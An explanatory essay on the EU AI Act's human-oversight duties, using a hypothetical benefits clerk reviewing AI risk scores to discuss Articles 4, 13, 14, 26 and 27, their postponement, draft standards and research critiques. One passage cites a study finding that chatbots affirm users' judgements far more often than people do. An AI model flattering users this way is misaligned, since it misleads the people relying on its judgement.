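*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the current text, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The amount of oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

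The fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be able to do. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week for help with rent. An AI system scores every claim from 0 to 100 for the risk that it contains an error. The office pays most claims automatically, but a clerk called Marta reviews the 100 with the highest scores before they are paid.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this means for Marta |
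|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that it makes more mistakes about self-employed people, whose income varies |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Noticing when she agrees with a score only because it is high |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing what a score of 95 means |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Paying a claim that has a high score |
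| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Halting the scoring |

Clause (c) is harder to satisfy than it looks. In this system, a score of 95 means that a claim ranks above 95 per cent of the others, not that it is 95 per cent likely to be wrong. If 20 of the 1,000 claims contain a serious error, and 12 of those are among the 100 that Marta reviews:

share of reviewed claims with a serious error = 12 ÷ 100 = 12%

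The other 88 claimants have made no serious mistake, and Marta would treat many of them unfairly if she read the score as a probability.

The article's key word is "enabled", which the text qualifies with "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could comply by supplying a clear manual and a good screen, even if Marta never learned to use them. Clause (b) also requires little. In the Berlin experiments, a warning about an automated aid helped far less than practice with its failures.

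A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, although a false match could do great harm there.

### What the provider explains and the deployer arranges

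Marta's knowledge of the system would come mainly from the provider's instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists their contents, which include the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, foreseeable risks, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, the provider must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups and what input data it needs. But the provider writes these instructions for the deployer, so the office has to get them to Marta in a form she can use.

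*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

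The article doesn't set training hours, require an examination or limit how many claims one person may review, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. American reactor operators, by contrast, must pass a licensing examination and a simulator test. A single standard for every high-risk use would be hard to write, since a benefits clerk and a radiologist need to know different things, but the Act doesn't require employers to design their own tests either.

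Authority may be as hard to secure as knowledge. If the office measures Marta by how many claims she clears in an hour, every override she has to justify in writing will count against her. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer should be. She writes that some are senior staff whom the company had let go and now pays as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. They may know the work well, but a contractor could be in a weak position to challenge the system's decisions.

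Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The original text required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and under the new text they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

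### What applies in December 2026

| Duty | Who owes it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: support AI literacy | Provider and deployer | Applies, in its weaker form |
| Article 13: supply instructions | Provider | Postponed |
| Article 14: make oversight possible | Provider | Postponed |
| Article 26: assign capable overseers | Deployer | Postponed |

The three postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law signed on 8 July, made the change. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up their authorities. It also states that the old literacy duty was a burden, particularly for small firms. National authorities gained their enforcement powers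 on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report (2026), but each authority can use these powers only once its government has set it up.

A provider that lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it changes that design significantly. Under the 2024 Act, however, systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030, whether or not they had changed. Marta could therefore work for several years with a system that the duties do not yet cover.

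The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a technical standard on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that providers who follow the standard comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

The oversight standard is still a draft, published on 7 August 2026 and open for comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN. It may now move quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) have adopted an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote if the comment stage goes well. The first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal, announced on 19 October, covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión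 Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. In November the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are made, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The draft's table of contents, also published by DIN, includes reaction times, overload, training material, tests for automation bias, and what to do when nobody could technically intervene in time. The overseer's place in the organisation's wider process isn't in any of the headings, although the text under them could still cover it. The draft is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, so it may give Marta's employer little help with training her. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guide to Article 14.

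### A fault outside the AI system

One Monday the tax agency's computers fail to send earnings records to the scoring system. The system treats a missing record as a mismatch, so hundreds of claims from people with jobs get high scores. Marta sees 100 high scores, as she does every week. She knows what the scores mean and not to trust them too much. She opens each claim, finds that the earnings don't match, and holds the payment while she asks for payslips.

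She makes this mistake because she does not know that the scores depend on the tax agency. The AI system is working as designed, so its screen may look normal.

Suppose she does become suspicious and presses the stop button. The scoring halts safely, but the office's payment software won't pay any claim without a score, so 1,000 households have no money for the rent. Paying everyone last month's amount and checking the claims later would be better. To see this, she has to know what happens to a claim after it leaves her screen, and that the office exists to pay eligible people on time as well as to catch errors.

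The Act's wording covers the four kinds of missing knowledge unevenly.

| Missing knowledge | Nearest provision | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the task | The instructions must state the AI system's intended purpose | What Marta's review is for |
| Place in the process | The instructions must describe input data, when appropriate | Who supplies the data and who relies on the scores |
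| Current state | Overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies | The state of the tax agency's data and the payment software |
| Consequences of a failure | The instructions must describe foreseeable risks | What stops elsewhere in the office, and how soon |

A lawyer could argue for a broader reading, because Article 26 requires the "necessary" competence and oversight is meant to protect fundamental rights. An overseer who might accidentally cut off 1,000 households arguably lacks that competence. The office's lawyer would reply that Article 14 mentions only the AI system's capacities and limitations, and that Article 26 leaves the office to organise its own work. No court has had to decide between the two readings, because the duties don't yet apply. The broader reading fits the law's aim better, but many employers will probably adopt the narrower one because it is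 easier to check and cheaper to follow.

Under Article 27, which is also postponed, a public body must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. It has to describe the process in which it will use the system, the people who may be affected, the risks to them, and what it will do if those risks materialise. This is roughly what Marta needs to know. The Act doesn't require anyone to show her the assessment, though doing so would take almost no effort.

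### What would make oversight effective

In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to propose four conditions for effective oversight, which *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) summarises. Overseers need "epistemic access", which means knowing enough about the system and understanding the consequences of their own interventions. They need the causal power to change the outcome. They also need self-control, which fatigue or threats can take away, and fitting intentions, which poor working conditions can erode.

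Article 14's clauses on understanding and stopping the system match the first two conditions, but Sterz and colleagues expect the overseer to know more than the article clearly requires. An overseer who understood the consequences of intervening would know how pressing the stop button affects the rent. Sterz and colleagues also argue that an overseer who meets the conditions is morally responsible for the result. By the same reasoning, it would be unfair to blame Marta for a failure she had no way of recognising.

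Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether a person is present. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. A person can take over when the AI fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that they do better together than either would alone.

Their framework also spreads the work over several people. Marta would check individual claims, an analyst would look for patterns over weeks, and a compliance officer would enforce the rules. Suppose that 100 of the week's 1,000 claimants are self-employed, and that they account for 40 of the 100 claims Marta reviews:

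self-employed people flagged = 40 ÷ 100 = 40%
everyone else flagged = 60 ÷ 900 ≈ 7%

Someone who opens one claim at a time could easily miss this difference, but an analyst with the week's records would see it at once. The difference might be justified if self-employed people make more mistakes, but somebody has to find out whether they do.

With this division of labour, Marta needn't understand everything herself, but it still relies on her telling the analyst when something looks odd and on the analyst listening. Gaube and colleagues offer their framework as a common starting point for research and practice. Nobody has yet shown that offices organised this way catch more errors.

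### Relations around the machine

Banks (2026) takes the point about other people further in *Humans-around-the-loop*. She thinks the Act treats oversight mainly as a relationship between one person and one machine. Drawing on sociology, she argues that professionals' expertise, and therefore their ability to oversee AI, exists only through their dealings with others. She focuses on their relations with colleagues, the system's developers, and the people their decisions affect.

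In the benefits office, a colleague at the next desk might mention that all her claims had mismatched earnings too. A developer could explain that the system counts a missing record as a mismatch. A claimant might insist that her employer had reported her wages as usual. Any of these conversations could expose the fault, even if nobody involved understood the whole system.

Banks worries that AI will make such conversations rarer, because a precise score looks certain and people may stop asking colleagues for advice. She cites a study in which leading chatbots affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the chatbots that did so. The study did not examine oversight, so it supports her worry only indirectly. The Berkeley group's work on aircraft carrier crews is more relevant, despite its limits.

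The Act does create some contact between these groups. Deployers must report risks to providers, and must tell workers and affected people that a high-risk system is in use. But a claimant can receive this notice without talking to Marta, and an employer could meet all of these duties while she worked alone.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence he reviewed suggested that people often can't, because they accept bad advice, override good advice, and sometimes add biases of their own.

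If he is right, an oversight rule can be worse than having no rule. It reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a system that would otherwise look too unreliable or unjust to use. When the system then hurts someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Army board that recommended reprimanding a Patriot officer in 2003 similarly placed the blame on the officer.

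The Dutch childcare benefit scandal shows part of what Green fears. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications, and officials reviewed those with high scores by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why a score was high. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Article 14 would at least have required an output that officials could interpret. It would not have changed the policy of reclaiming a whole year's benefit over a small error, which caused much of the damage.

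Green wanted agencies to show that using an algorithm was appropriate and to produce evidence that people could oversee it as planned. The public would review both before the agency could use the algorithm. The AI Act requires only part of this. For most uses on its high-risk list, including public benefits, the provider assesses its own compliance.

### The case for keeping the duty

Gaube and colleagues defend human oversight but accept that it fails easily and that, when poorly designed, it can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They argue that oversight should be one layer of a larger system for managing risk and can't deal with every risk alone. The Act takes the same approach, since it also requires providers to manage risks, test accuracy and control the quality of their data. The law therefore doesn't rely on Marta alone,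 but this doesn't show that her oversight works.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford and one of Gaube's co-authors, argued in 2024 for treating overseers' weakness as a problem of institutional design. Democracies do not assume that officials are wise and honest, so they require officials to give reasons, share decisions and answer to others. Laux proposes applying similar principles to the people who oversee AI. For example, a second clerk could decide a sample of Marta's claims without seeing the scores or her answers.

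If the duty were removed, clerks would still review scores, because employers want someone to handle the difficult cases, but the clerks would lose a legal claim to instructions, training and the authority to disagree. An employer can answer Green's strongest point, which is about evidence, without giving up human oversight.

The amount of evidence the law will require is undecided. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would record that Marta had attended a course and had a stop button. In an experiment, the office could add 20 wrongly scored claims to her queue and count how many she corrected, or simulate a missing delivery of tax records and see whether she pressed the button. The office could try both before December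 2027, without waiting for the standard.
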